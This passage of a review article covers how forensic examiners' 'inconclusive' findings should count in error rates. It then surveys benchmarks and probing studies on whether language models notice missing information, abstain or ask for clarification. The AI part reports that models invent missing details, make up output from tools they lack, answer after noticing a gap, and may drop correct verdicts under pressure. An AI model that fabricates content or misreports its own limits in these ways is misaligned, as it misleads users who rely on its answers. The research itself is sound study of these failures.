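The imbalance particularly harms innocent suspects. Their guns are unlikely to have been used in the crime, so they have a good chance of receiving an "inconclusive" where an elimination would have helped to clear them. Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* quotes Gary Wells, a researcher on the cartridge-case study, calling this "a terrible injustice to innocent people". Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may present inconclusive results as evidence of guilt.

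The meaning of "inconclusive" depends on the field, the items and the examiners' habits, so telling jurors that it always means "probably a different gun" would not fix the problem. In the fingerprint study that Luby and Kadane reanalyzed, examiners failed to reach a definite answer on 63% of same-source pairs and 29% of different-source pairs, so the lack of an answer favored the same finger by about 2.2 to one. In a study of bullets, the corresponding figures were 22% and 66%, which favored different guns by about three to one.

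### Five ways to score the same answers

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court said judges should ordinarily consider a technique's error rate before admitting expert testimony. Researchers therefore have to decide how to count inconclusive answers when they calculate that rate. The table applies five rules to the counts from Guyll and colleagues.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different source | Error rate, same source |
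|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Count them as correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Count them as wrong | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| Count them as eliminations | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Count each as half an error | 18.5% | 3.3% |

Leaving inconclusive findings out of an error rate makes sense for someone who has heard a definite answer and wants to know how often such answers are wrong. Kukucka (2022) argues for this in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, using a handwriting study in which examiners wrongly attributed samples from different writers to the same writer 114 times. Dividing by all 3,713 decisions on samples from different writers gives an error rate of 3.1%, but dividing by the 3,166 that weren't inconclusive gives 3.6%. In his view, the lower figure effectively treats the inconclusives as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to Kukucka*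 that their study doesn't count inconclusives as correct in its true-positive and true-negative rates, and that his figure is one of many they report.

Leaving inconclusive findings out of the score lets examiners choose which comparisons count. Guyll and colleagues imagine two techniques that would both score 100% on 100 same-source pairs, although one identifies every pair and the other identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive.

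Counting "inconclusive" as correct makes sense when the marks really are insufficient, because the examiner has described the evidence accurately. But it gives the same credit to an examiner who avoids an easy comparison. Dror and Scurich pointed out in 2020 that anyone could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. In *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* (2021), Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply that such an examiner would be useless and soon out of business. But they concede that milder overuse of "inconclusive" also lowers the error rate, and that examiners may be more cautious in a test than in real cases.

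The argument for counting inconclusive findings as wrong is that the researchers in these studies know the correct answer. Scientific American's *The Field of Firearms Forensics Is Flawed* compares the tests to a true/false exam, where "I don't know" is not an option. Counting inconclusive findings as wrong prevents examiners from using caution as an excuse not to answer. It also penalizes them for admitting that a case has too few marks to reach a conclusion, since a guess would earn a better score on average.

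Hofmann and colleagues propose counting inconclusive findings as eliminations, according to CSAFE's summary of their work. This makes sense for examiners who say "inconclusive" because their laboratory forbids eliminations. But it works badly when a worn Beretta cartridge case shows some agreement but not enough for an identification, because the rule would then record a false elimination that the examiner never made.

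### Can an inconclusive be wrong?

To distinguish justified inconclusives from unjustified ones, Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of independent experts, or the majority of a study's participants, decide whether each pair contains enough information for a definite answer. They would count "inconclusive" as an error when the pair contains enough information, and a definite answer as an error when it doesn't, even if that answer happens to be true.

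Of all the scoring rules, this one comes closest to testing whether the question is underdetermined, because it uses the panel's judgment in place of a fully competent reader's. It also drew the sharpest criticism. In a commentary on Dror and Scurich's paper, Weller and Morris (2020) describe a same-source pair that 26 examiners judged. Ten called it a match, 16 called it inconclusive and none eliminated it. The majority vote would make "inconclusive" the right answer, so the ten examiners who were correct about the source would be marked wrong. Weller and Morris say that the proposal confuses agreement between examiners with accuracy, and that it is circular to measure examiners' accuracy by assuming it.

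Dror and Scurich answered that a correct conclusion can still be unjustified. They are right in principle, since a coin toss would be correct half the time. But it is hard to believe that the ten examiners were guessing at random, because the chance that all ten would then choose "identification" was 1 in 1,024. They may have shared a habit of favoring identification, or they may have seen something that the majority missed. The vote doesn't show which explanation is right, but results on similar different-source pairs could.

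Biedermann and Kotsoglou reject the idea that an inconclusive finding can be an error. They argue that an error is a false statement about whether two cartridge cases came from the same gun, and an examiner who says "inconclusive" has made no statement about that. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2021 paper in which Arkes and Koehler likewise hold that an inconclusive finding is a statement that the evidence is insufficient, and is neither correct nor incorrect.

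Biedermann and Kotsoglou add that evidence alone is never enough to determine a conclusion, because the examiner must also judge how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the harm of an inconclusive is rated 1, a false elimination 20 and a false identification 100. Identification then has the lowest expected harm only if the probability that the samples came from a single gun is above 99%, and elimination only if it is below 5%. Between those limits, the examiner should report an inconclusive. Different ratings would move the limits, so competent examiners could differ. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory in a similar way to defend the inconclusive option against the charge that it is inadequate.

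This is a good argument against an answer key with an undisclosed standard, but it doesn't show that every inconclusive finding is beyond criticism. "The marks are insufficient for a 99% standard" is a claim about the evidence that can be false. It would have been false for most of the HiPoint pairs, since examiners who were willing to answer nearly always answered correctly. The two sides are partly discussing different claims, one about the gun and the other about the marks.

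The official wording encourages the confusion. Biedermann and Kotsoglou quote the US Department of Justice's definition of an inconclusive fingerprint finding, which refers to insufficient features "such that the examiner is unable to identify or exclude". That phrase covers both prints that nobody could match and prints that the particular examiner could not match.

### Albright's case for removing the option

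Albright would rather examiners answered every time. He imagines placing each comparison on a scale of similarity. Same-source pairs tend to score high and different-source pairs low, but the two groups overlap. An examiner who may say "inconclusive" sets two cutoffs, identifies everything above the upper one, eliminates everything below the lower one and declines to decide the rest. These are the hard comparisons, so nobody learns how well the examiner would have done on them.

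Suppose an examiner is right on 99% of 800 easy comparisons and would be right on 65% of 200 hard ones. If the examiner calls all the hard ones inconclusive, the error rate among definite answers is 1%. If the examiner gives definite answers on those too, 70 more mistakes bring the total to 78 and the error rate to 7.8%, though the examiner's skill is the same. Albright calls the low error rates that come from this kind of selection "uninformative products of circular reasoning".

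He proposes that examiners choose between identification and elimination for every pair and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Researchers could then measure how often each examiner is right at each level. If an examiner's "fairly confident" identifications proved correct 80% of the time in tests, a court could use that figure to interpret the same rating in a real case.

The breakdown of inconclusive results by type in the cartridge-case study supports his diagnosis. Almost all type C results came from comparisons of cartridge cases fired by different guns, so the examiners who declined to answer still knew a good deal.

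Albright's remedy is more doubtful in court, where a forced answer could help to convict someone. He replies that jurors would hear the probability along with the answer and could decide how much certainty they need. He thinks examiners overstep when they withhold evidence that seems too weak. Biedermann and Kotsoglou also want to leave the decision to the jury, but they conclude that examiners should give no opinion about the source at all.

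Cartridge cases left in the rain also have fewer readable marks than those in a laboratory test, so "fairly confident" might no longer mean 80%. Albright acknowledges this and hopes that experienced examiners lower their confidence to match. He cites studies of eyewitnesses, whose confidence predicted accuracy about equally well under good and bad viewing conditions, but says this remains an open question for firearms examiners. As with any single probability, a rating near the middle of the scale would not show whether the uncertainty came from the marks or the examiner.

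### Publishing the whole table

Swofford and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, think the argument over scoring arose because people tried to fit three possible answers into two error rates. They illustrate this with four imaginary methods. Each cell below gives the percentages of identifications, inconclusives and exclusions, in that order.

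| Method | Same source | Different source | Likelihood ratio of an inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | Never occurs |
| 3 | 89 / 10 / 1 | 1 / 40 / 59 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 59 / 40 / 1 | 1 / 10 / 89 | 4 |

Methods 1 and 2 both have no errors, yet Method 1 is worthless and Method 2 is perfect. Methods 3 and 4 both have error rates of 1%, but starting from even odds, an inconclusive result lowers the probability of a common source to 20% with Method 3 and raises it to 80% with Method 4. Error rates alone don't show these differences, so Swofford and colleagues want laboratories to publish all six percentages, which they call a 2 × 3 table. Weller and Morris had made much the same proposal in 2020.

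The table shows method performance, or how well the method's results distinguish same-source from different-source pairs. Swofford and colleagues separate this from method conformance, or whether the examiner followed the method's procedures. An inconclusive finding is neither correct nor incorrect in terms of performance, but it can be appropriate or inappropriate depending on whether the examiner followed those procedures.

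Suppose a laboratory's method requires at least ten matching features for an identification. "Inconclusive" is then an appropriate answer for an examiner who finds six, but not for one who finds twelve. Identifying the source from six features is also inappropriate, even if the answer is true, because the laboratory's test results don't apply to examiners who ignore its rules. An identification from twelve features is appropriate even if it is false. Judging answers by whether they follow the method preserves Dror and Scurich's idea that an inconclusive can be unjustified, without calling a true answer an error.

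Swofford and colleagues also ask for a 3 × 3 table showing how often two examiners or laboratories give the same result for the same items. Laboratories can fill it in from real cases because it doesn't require knowing the true answers. If examiners often disagree, the group's average performance is a poor guide to any one examiner's.

If a laboratory forbids eliminations based on individual marks, however, an examiner who sees gross disagreement and writes "inconclusive" has conformed to the method exactly. The result is therefore appropriate, even though the marks do not leave the question open. The 2 × 3 table would expose this problem indirectly, because nearly all the laboratory's inconclusives would fall in the different-source row. Judging conformance also requires explicit criteria, and the AFTE's "sufficient agreement" is not very explicit.

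### Separating difficult items from reluctant examiners

Luby and Kadane ask how many inconclusive answers come from the examiners and how many from the items. They imagine two studies in which a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In the first, they come from two reluctant examiners out of eight, who call every item inconclusive while the other six always give definite answers. In the second, they come from one difficult item out of four, which all eight examiners call inconclusive while giving definite answers on the rest.

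To measure this, they calculate the inconclusive rate for each examiner and each item, then divide the variance among examiners by the sum of the variances among examiners and among items. The result is 1 for the study with two reluctant examiners and 0 for the study with one difficult item. Real examiners see different items, so Luby and Kadane also fit a model in which the probability of a definite answer is 1/(1 + e^−(a + b)), where a is the examiner's tendency to commit and b is how readily the item allows a definite answer.

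In the model, examiners account for 20% of the inconclusives on different-source fingerprints. For different-source bullets, the share is 87%, even among examiners who sometimes made eliminations based on individual marks. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that the fingerprint share may be low partly because the items were more varied.

They then add the examiners' share of the inconclusives to the ordinary errors and call the total a failure rate. For the bullets, the reported error rate was 0.8%, and 57.5% of answers were inconclusive. Adding the examiners' share, 87% of that 57.5%, gives a failure rate of about 51%. For the fingerprints, the rate rises from 0.1% to about 4%.

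Agreement between examiners doesn't always mean an item is difficult, because they may all be following the same rule. Bullet examiners who never eliminated on individual marks called nearly every different-source pair inconclusive. There was almost no variation among them, so the simple variance calculation attributed only 25% of their inconclusives to examiners. The model's estimate was 99.5%, which seems much closer to the truth. If everyone in a study followed such a rule, both variances would be zero and the simple ratio would be undefined.

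In *‘Inconclusives’*, a 2026 commentary on their paper, Biedermann welcomes the close look at individual examiners but objects to some of the language. Biedermann argues that "inconclusive" is something an examiner says, never a property of an item, which can only be more or less difficult to decide. Biedermann also asks how a share of the inconclusives in a study can count as potential errors if no single inconclusive can be an error, and what a court should make of a "failure rate".

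Using the word carefully keeps the report separate from what it is supposed to describe. But it doesn't settle whether a given pair has enough marks for a decision, which Biedermann calls the pair's assertability.

Biedermann would prefer to abandon the three-way scale. Examiners would instead report how strongly the observed marks support one source rather than two, and the court would draw the conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 0.18 for the word "inconclusive" averages over clear and smeared marks, whereas a ratio for the marks themselves would vary with the evidence in each case. Calculating that ratio requires data on how common particular marks are, and Biedermann admits that the lack of such data helps to keep the old scale in use.

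### What Texas has adopted

The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, took up the NIST researchers' proposal after a complaint about a murder conviction. A jury convicted Nanon Williams in 1995 after a police examiner testified that a deformed bullet from the victim's body was .25 caliber, like Williams's gun, and that there was "no way in the world" that another man's .22 pistol had fired it. Later testing showed that the .22 had fired the bullet. According to the commission's *Final Report on Complaint*, the examiner had stated the caliber without examining the bullet under a microscope, and nobody had originally submitted the .22 for comparison.

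"Inconclusive" would have been a better answer than the one the jury heard, although the evidence could settle the question once someone examined it properly. In its 2024 report, the commission recommends that laboratories define each possible conclusion, state whether they use the types of inconclusive, and include both tables that Swofford and colleagues describe once the data exist. It tells examiners not to present error rates from large studies as the accuracy of a result in a particular case, and not to claim absolute certainty that two marks share a source.

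The commission has set up a working group to put this into practice. Reed reports in *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations* that one practitioner expects the first stage to be difficult. Each laboratory needs results from its own method, on items that resemble the evidence in the case. For example, a table based on Hi-Point firearms would greatly overstate the significance of an inconclusive finding for a Beretta.

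## What language models do when information is missing

Suppose a user gives a language model the shipping bill with the unrecorded handling fee and asks what each of the five consignees owes. To reply well, the model has to detect that the fee is missing and attribute the difficulty to the problem, not to its own arithmetic. It then has to reflect this in its reply, for example by requesting the fee. If it replies "100 pounds each", we can't tell which step went wrong.

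"Noticing" is shorthand here for something researchers can observe. Either the model calls the question unanswerable when a researcher asks for a judgment, or the reasoning text it writes before its answer mentions the gap. (Probes of a model's internal states are another way to look for it.)

### The overall picture in 2025

The broadest measurements come from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. Doing the same to the complete shipping problem would leave only "How much does each consignee pay?"

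The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A reply that adds caveats or answers only part of the question can also count as abstaining. A small language model marked the replies and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample, so differences of a few points between models may mean little.

The tested models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a test of medical diagnosis. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Size hardly mattered. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

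Training models to reason, by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, and they often invented the missing information. Yet the training did help s1.1 answer more of the answerable questions correctly than its parent model.

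More reasoning didn't improve abstention either. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a version from each stage of training, which gives some idea of which stages make a model less likely to abstain. The model abstained more often on most kinds of unanswerable question as it learned from example replies and people's preferences. But on questions whose context lacks key details, abstention fell sharply while the model was learning from example replies. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered abstention again. Kirichenko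 and colleagues suspect that the examples included few incomplete problems and that rewarding correct answers biases models toward definite ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them by changing the training data.

### Noticing that something is missing

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues measured how often models notice that information is missing, separately from how often they abstain. They gave incomplete problems to two open reasoning models and had another language model check whether they recognized in their reasoning that information was missing. The checker found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did so on 52.9% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 45.3%.

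General expressions of doubt are a poor sign that a model has noticed missing information. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their grader read the reasoning text as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but more of them were about answerable questions. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, which its developers trained to write "Wait" and criticize its own steps.

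Another approach is to ask a model whether a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did this with ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most of the models flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions.

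Many models also flagged a lot of the clear questions, which makes this result less impressive. If a model flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag is only about 1.2, so a flag is very weak evidence that a question is ambiguous. GPT-4 instead flagged too few questions. Without supporting text, it flagged just 15% of the ambiguous ones and about 10% of the clear ones.

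Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. The models became better at recognizing clear questions as clear, but on the whole they didn't recognize more of the ambiguous ones, which they should have done if they were using the passages to look for rival interpretations. Su and Cardie think relevant text acts mainly as a cue that the question has an answer. If so, a chatbot that looks things up before replying may be more likely to overlook an ambiguity.

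### Gaps in images and documents

Some gaps are much easier to notice than others. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) collected 2,079 questions about long documents and about images in science and engineering problems. They made roughly half unanswerable with 22 kinds of changes to the evidence or the question.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained for each type of alteration. The prompt urged it to abstain and warned of consequences for wrong answers. This should make a model more willing to abstain when it notices a gap, so the differences between rows probably depend more on how often the model noticed the gap than on how willing it was to abstain.

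| Alteration | Questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **Science and engineering images** | | |
| Question rewritten to require unavailable information | 65 | 78.5% |
| Several interpretations made valid | 48 | 45.8% |
| Image blurred, darkened or obstructed | 60 | 43.3% |
| Part of the image masked or cropped away | 80 | 26.2% |
| **Long documents** | | |
| Text or whole pages hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
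| Numbers changed or table columns distorted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question moved to a period the document doesn't cover | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory captions, units or currencies added | 85 | 37.6% |

Sonnet 4.5 did best when the question was flawed or the evidence was plainly absent, and worst when the question was sensible and the evidence looked usable. That is discouraging for cases like the mushroom photographed from above, where nothing in the picture shows that the answer depends on the spores.

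Some rows don't cleanly test underdetermination. If someone changes a number in a table, a reader who sees only the changed document may find a definite answer in it. Madhusudhan and colleagues tried to remove such cases by having two models check each altered question and discarding those that both could answer with a justification, and people reviewed a sample. But the checking models came from the same families as the tested ones, so the screening may have favored gaps that these models can recognize.

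### Attributing the difficulty to the question or to the model

A model may notice a difficulty but be wrong about its source. UA-Bench, which Ren and colleagues published in April 2026, tests 18 models on this with more than 3,500 questions. For each question, a model must either answer, reply "data uncertain" if the difficulty comes from the question, or reply "model uncertain" if it comes from the model itself.

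Researchers can collect unanswerable questions in advance, but the questions that exceed a model's abilities vary by model. For the second kind, Ren and colleagues therefore used the answerable questions that each model failed to answer correctly. They calculated two F1 scores, which combine precision (how often a label is right when the model uses it) with recall (what share of the relevant cases get the label).

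For data uncertainty, let a be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and b the share of its failed answerable questions that it gives the same label. To correct for the different sizes of the two groups, precision is a/(a + b). Recall is a. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), then simplifies to:

DU-F1 = 2a/(1 + a + b)

For model uncertainty, let c be the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels "model uncertain", and d the share of unanswerable questions with that label:

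MU-F1 = 2c/(1 + c + d)

In a hypothetical example, a model labels 80% of unanswerable questions "data uncertain" and 15% "model uncertain". It labels 50% of its failures "data uncertain" and 20% "model uncertain", and gives wrong answers to the rest. Its DU-F1 is 1.6/2.3, or about 70%, and its MU-F1 is 0.4/1.35, or about 30%.

A model that labeled everything "data uncertain" would have a DU-F1 of 66.7%, since a and b would both be 1. Many published scores are close to this. For example, Qwen3-8B had a DU-F1 of 69.8% on knowledge questions but an MU-F1 of 4.0%. These scores are roughly what we would expect from a model that attributes most of its difficulties to the question.

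The next table gives results for some of the models on mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 78.9% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 80.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 57.6% | 70.7% |

Qwen3-235B has an ordinary variant and a reasoning ("thinking") variant. They solved about the same share of the answerable problems, but the ordinary variant scored 84.8% for recognizing its own limits and the thinking variant scored 0.0%. The scoring formula implies that the ordinary variant labeled at least 74% of its failures "model uncertain" and the thinking variant labeled almost none that way.

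AbstentionBench mostly exposes models that answer open questions instead of abstaining. The thinking variant may make the opposite error, a false "cannot be determined" verdict, when it fails to solve a problem that has an answer and then reports that the problem is defective.

The scores alone don't prove that this happened, because the variant could also have given wrong answers without expressing doubt. Its DU-F1 implies that it attributed about 55% of its failures to the question if it correctly labeled 80% of the unanswerable problems, but about 16% if it correctly labeled 60%.

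Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models come to strongly expect that a solution exists and blame the question when they can't find one. This explanation is a little awkward, since a model with that expectation should be slow to call a problem incomplete. Reasoning also doesn't always have this effect. On knowledge questions, turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's MU-F1 from 55.2% to 65.0%.

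In the examples, models mistook gaps in their own knowledge for flaws in the question, and also made the reverse mistake. One question asks for the text of a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another asks how many pounds of chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make together in 12 hours if Marissa makes three-quarters as much in one hour as Ruiz makes in two. If Ruiz makes r pounds an hour, Marissa makes 1.5r and the total is 30r, so the problem has no numerical answer without r. Models often wrote down expressions like these but then said the problem was their own inability to find the values.

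These mistakes lead to the wrong next step. A model that labels the Wikipedia question vague will prompt the user for clarification instead of looking up the page's history. If a model classifies the chocolate problem as solvable but beyond its ability, it may search for a number that isn't there.

A model's decision to decline a question seems to be partly separate from its explanation for declining. When Ren and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct and GPT-5 mini for a reason on one set of difficult knowledge questions, the models used the two uncertainty labels combined about as often as they said "I don't know" when they weren't asked for one.

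### Acting on a gap the model has noticed

Models often note in their reasoning that information is missing and then answer anyway. Gu and colleagues' measurements let us separate these cases from those where the model never mentioned the gap. In the table, every abstention counts as a case where the model noticed the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

| Model and condition | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Abstained |
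|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3, extra training (77.8% noticed) | 22.2% | 14.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3, extra training (69.4% noticed) | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3, prompt to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, extra training | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, prompt to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |

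Before extra training, DeepSeek and Qwen3 abstained on only about 40% of the gaps they noticed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention on incomplete problems raised this share to 81% for DeepSeek and to either 82% or 92% for Qwen3. Qwen3 has two rows for extra training because Gu and colleagues give two figures for how many gaps it noticed, 77.8% in their text and 69.4% in their main results. Judge-Then-Solve, a method that trains a model to decide whether a problem can be answered before it starts solving, raises the share to over 99%.

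In every row, though, more failures came from gaps the model did not detect than from gaps it detected but did not act on. Even if the original Qwen3 had abstained whenever it detected a gap, it would have abstained on only 52.9% of the incomplete problems.

Prompting the models to first check for missing information worked about as well as the extra training. It also shortened Qwen3's average reply to incomplete problems from 2,840 tokens to about 960. But accuracy on complete problems fell from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen3 and from 91.8% to 89.1% for DeepSeek.

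Models ask the user for the missing detail even less often. When Su and Cardie had their models answer the ambiguous questions, the models asked clarifying questions in at most about 5% of replies, and Claude 3.5 models asked most often. A model that flags 60% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them would therefore ask for clarification on at most about one in twelve of the questions it flags. The models asked even less often when they were also given the Wikipedia passages.

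The models may have answered directly partly because the researchers had asked them to answer the questions. Asking for clarification also isn't always the best response to an ambiguous question. Most users would find a reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* more convenient than a clarifying question, but that reply would count as a direct answer.

Prompts also had a large effect on how often the models abstained on the image and document questions. Under a standard prompt, which allowed abstention but didn't encourage it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable image questions, GPT-5 on 4.9% and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL on 4.0%. Under the prompt that urged abstention, those rates rose to 41.7%, 37.2% and 18.2%. On the document questions, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17.0% to 71.2% and GPT-5's from 2.0% to 53.5%.

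Judging from the overall abstention rates, Sonnet 4.5 declined only about 5% of the answerable image questions under the stricter prompt, and GPT-5 about 11%. This suggests that the prompt did not simply make the models decline more of everything. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have some signal of uncertainty but suppress it by default. That seems right for at least part of the effect.

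The researchers asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated any rating of 3 or below as an abstention. When GPT-5 was not urged to abstain, this method caught 39.0% of the unanswerable image questions and 58.6% of the unanswerable document questions.

Having another instance of the model check each answer had a larger effect. When Sonnet 4.5 both answered and checked under the standard prompt, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable image questions, but the share of answerable ones it got right fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. None of the tested arrangements exceeded 65% on both measures.

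### When the user presses for an answer

After a model has correctly said that the handling fee is missing, the user may reply, "I just need a number." This adds no evidence, so the verdict should stay the same. The model can still help by giving a figure based on an assumed fee, as long as it keeps saying that the fee is an assumption.

Most of the experiments above end after one reply, so they don't directly measure whether a model keeps abstaining when a user insists on an answer. But Sonnet 4.5's jump from 1.2% to 41.7% came from a change in the instructions, with the evidence unchanged. A tendency to abstain that depends so heavily on instructions might also weaken under such pressure.

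Madhusudhan and colleagues also tested something closer to repeated pressure, letting the checking model send an answer back for revision for up to three rounds. This reduced GPT-5's abstention on unanswerable image questions from 61.7% to 45.8%, and on unanswerable document questions from 69.4% to 48.9%. But Sonnet 4.5 changed much less, and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL abstained more on the image questions. The checking model also helped decide when to abstain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking again.

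Some developers use a benchmark called MASK to test honesty under pressure. A good score is some evidence that a model won't lie under pressure, but the model could still abandon a correct verdict without lying if a user's insistence led it to treat a guess as an established answer.

### Newer models

None of the tests above included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025, and their failure rates may be a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

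Models had clearly improved by April 2026, when Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those results, the model avoided inventing content on 93.8% of prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It did so on 84.8% of prompts that called for abilities it lacked, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often made up the output of a tool they didn't have, whereas Mythos Preview correctly attributed the problem to its own limits by saying that it lacked the tool, and suggested an alternative. It scored 80.0% on handling false premises, only slightly better than its predecessor's 76.0%.

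A missing attachment is easier to notice than a detail cropped out of an image, so these results don't show how well Mythos Preview would do on a photograph that looks adequate but lacks the feature needed to settle the question.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described a model that fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This is a better policy than abstaining whenever anything is missing, and a benchmark that rewarded only abstention could penalize it. This description is OpenAI's own account of its product, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how often the model behaves this way.

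Users may find that later versions fall short of it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in late November that GPT-6.2 Astra has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and it concerns users' intentions more than missing facts. But a model that misjudges what the user wants will also have trouble judging which missing facts are worth asking about.

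## Whether models hold a separate internal signal for unanswerable questions

When a model confidently answers a question that the evidence doesn't settle, its internal states may or may not reflect that the evidence is insufficient. Researchers with access to those states can look for a signal of this. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole question before the model starts to answer.

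### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labeled examples, such as 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, and then test the probe on new ones. The model itself doesn't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the idea.

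A probe that works on new questions shows that the hidden states contain something that correlates with the label, which could be answerability or a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of questions. The model also may not use this information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that hidden states can include leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a more complex classifier might find it, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether the replies change.

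To test for a separate signal, we can sort questions into those the model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly and those that have no answer. If "unanswerable" were only low confidence, a single score would rank the correctly answered questions highest, the wrongly answered ones lower and the unanswerable ones lowest. A separate signal would give the first two groups similar scores, because both have answers. In the mushroom example, a beginner who misreads a good spore slide would score like a specialist who reads it correctly, and unlike anyone who has only the photograph.

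### Unanswerability directions and steering

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models questions with passages that did not always contain the answer. When the prompt did not mention that a question might be unanswerable, the models' F1 scores for detecting such questions ranged from 5.7% to 46.3%. Linear probes on the same models scored 75.5% to 90.4%.

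The researchers then removed from one model's hidden states the component that let a linear classifier separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's own F1 score fell from 50.1% to 31.2%, which suggests that it had been using this information. But its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal did some wider damage.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. On datasets they hadn't used to find the direction, the method's recall fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained probe. Heindrich, Torr and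 colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, likewise found that the performance of answerability probes varied widely outside their training data.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its hidden states while it runs. When Lavi and colleagues pushed hard toward "unanswerable", the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. When they pushed the other way, the rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly affects how readily the models abstain, but a strong push mostly causes over-abstention and doesn't make them much better at choosing which questions to decline.

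Neither study compared unanswerable questions with answerable ones that the models got wrong. The probes and directions might therefore have picked up general difficulty.

### Wagner's two axes

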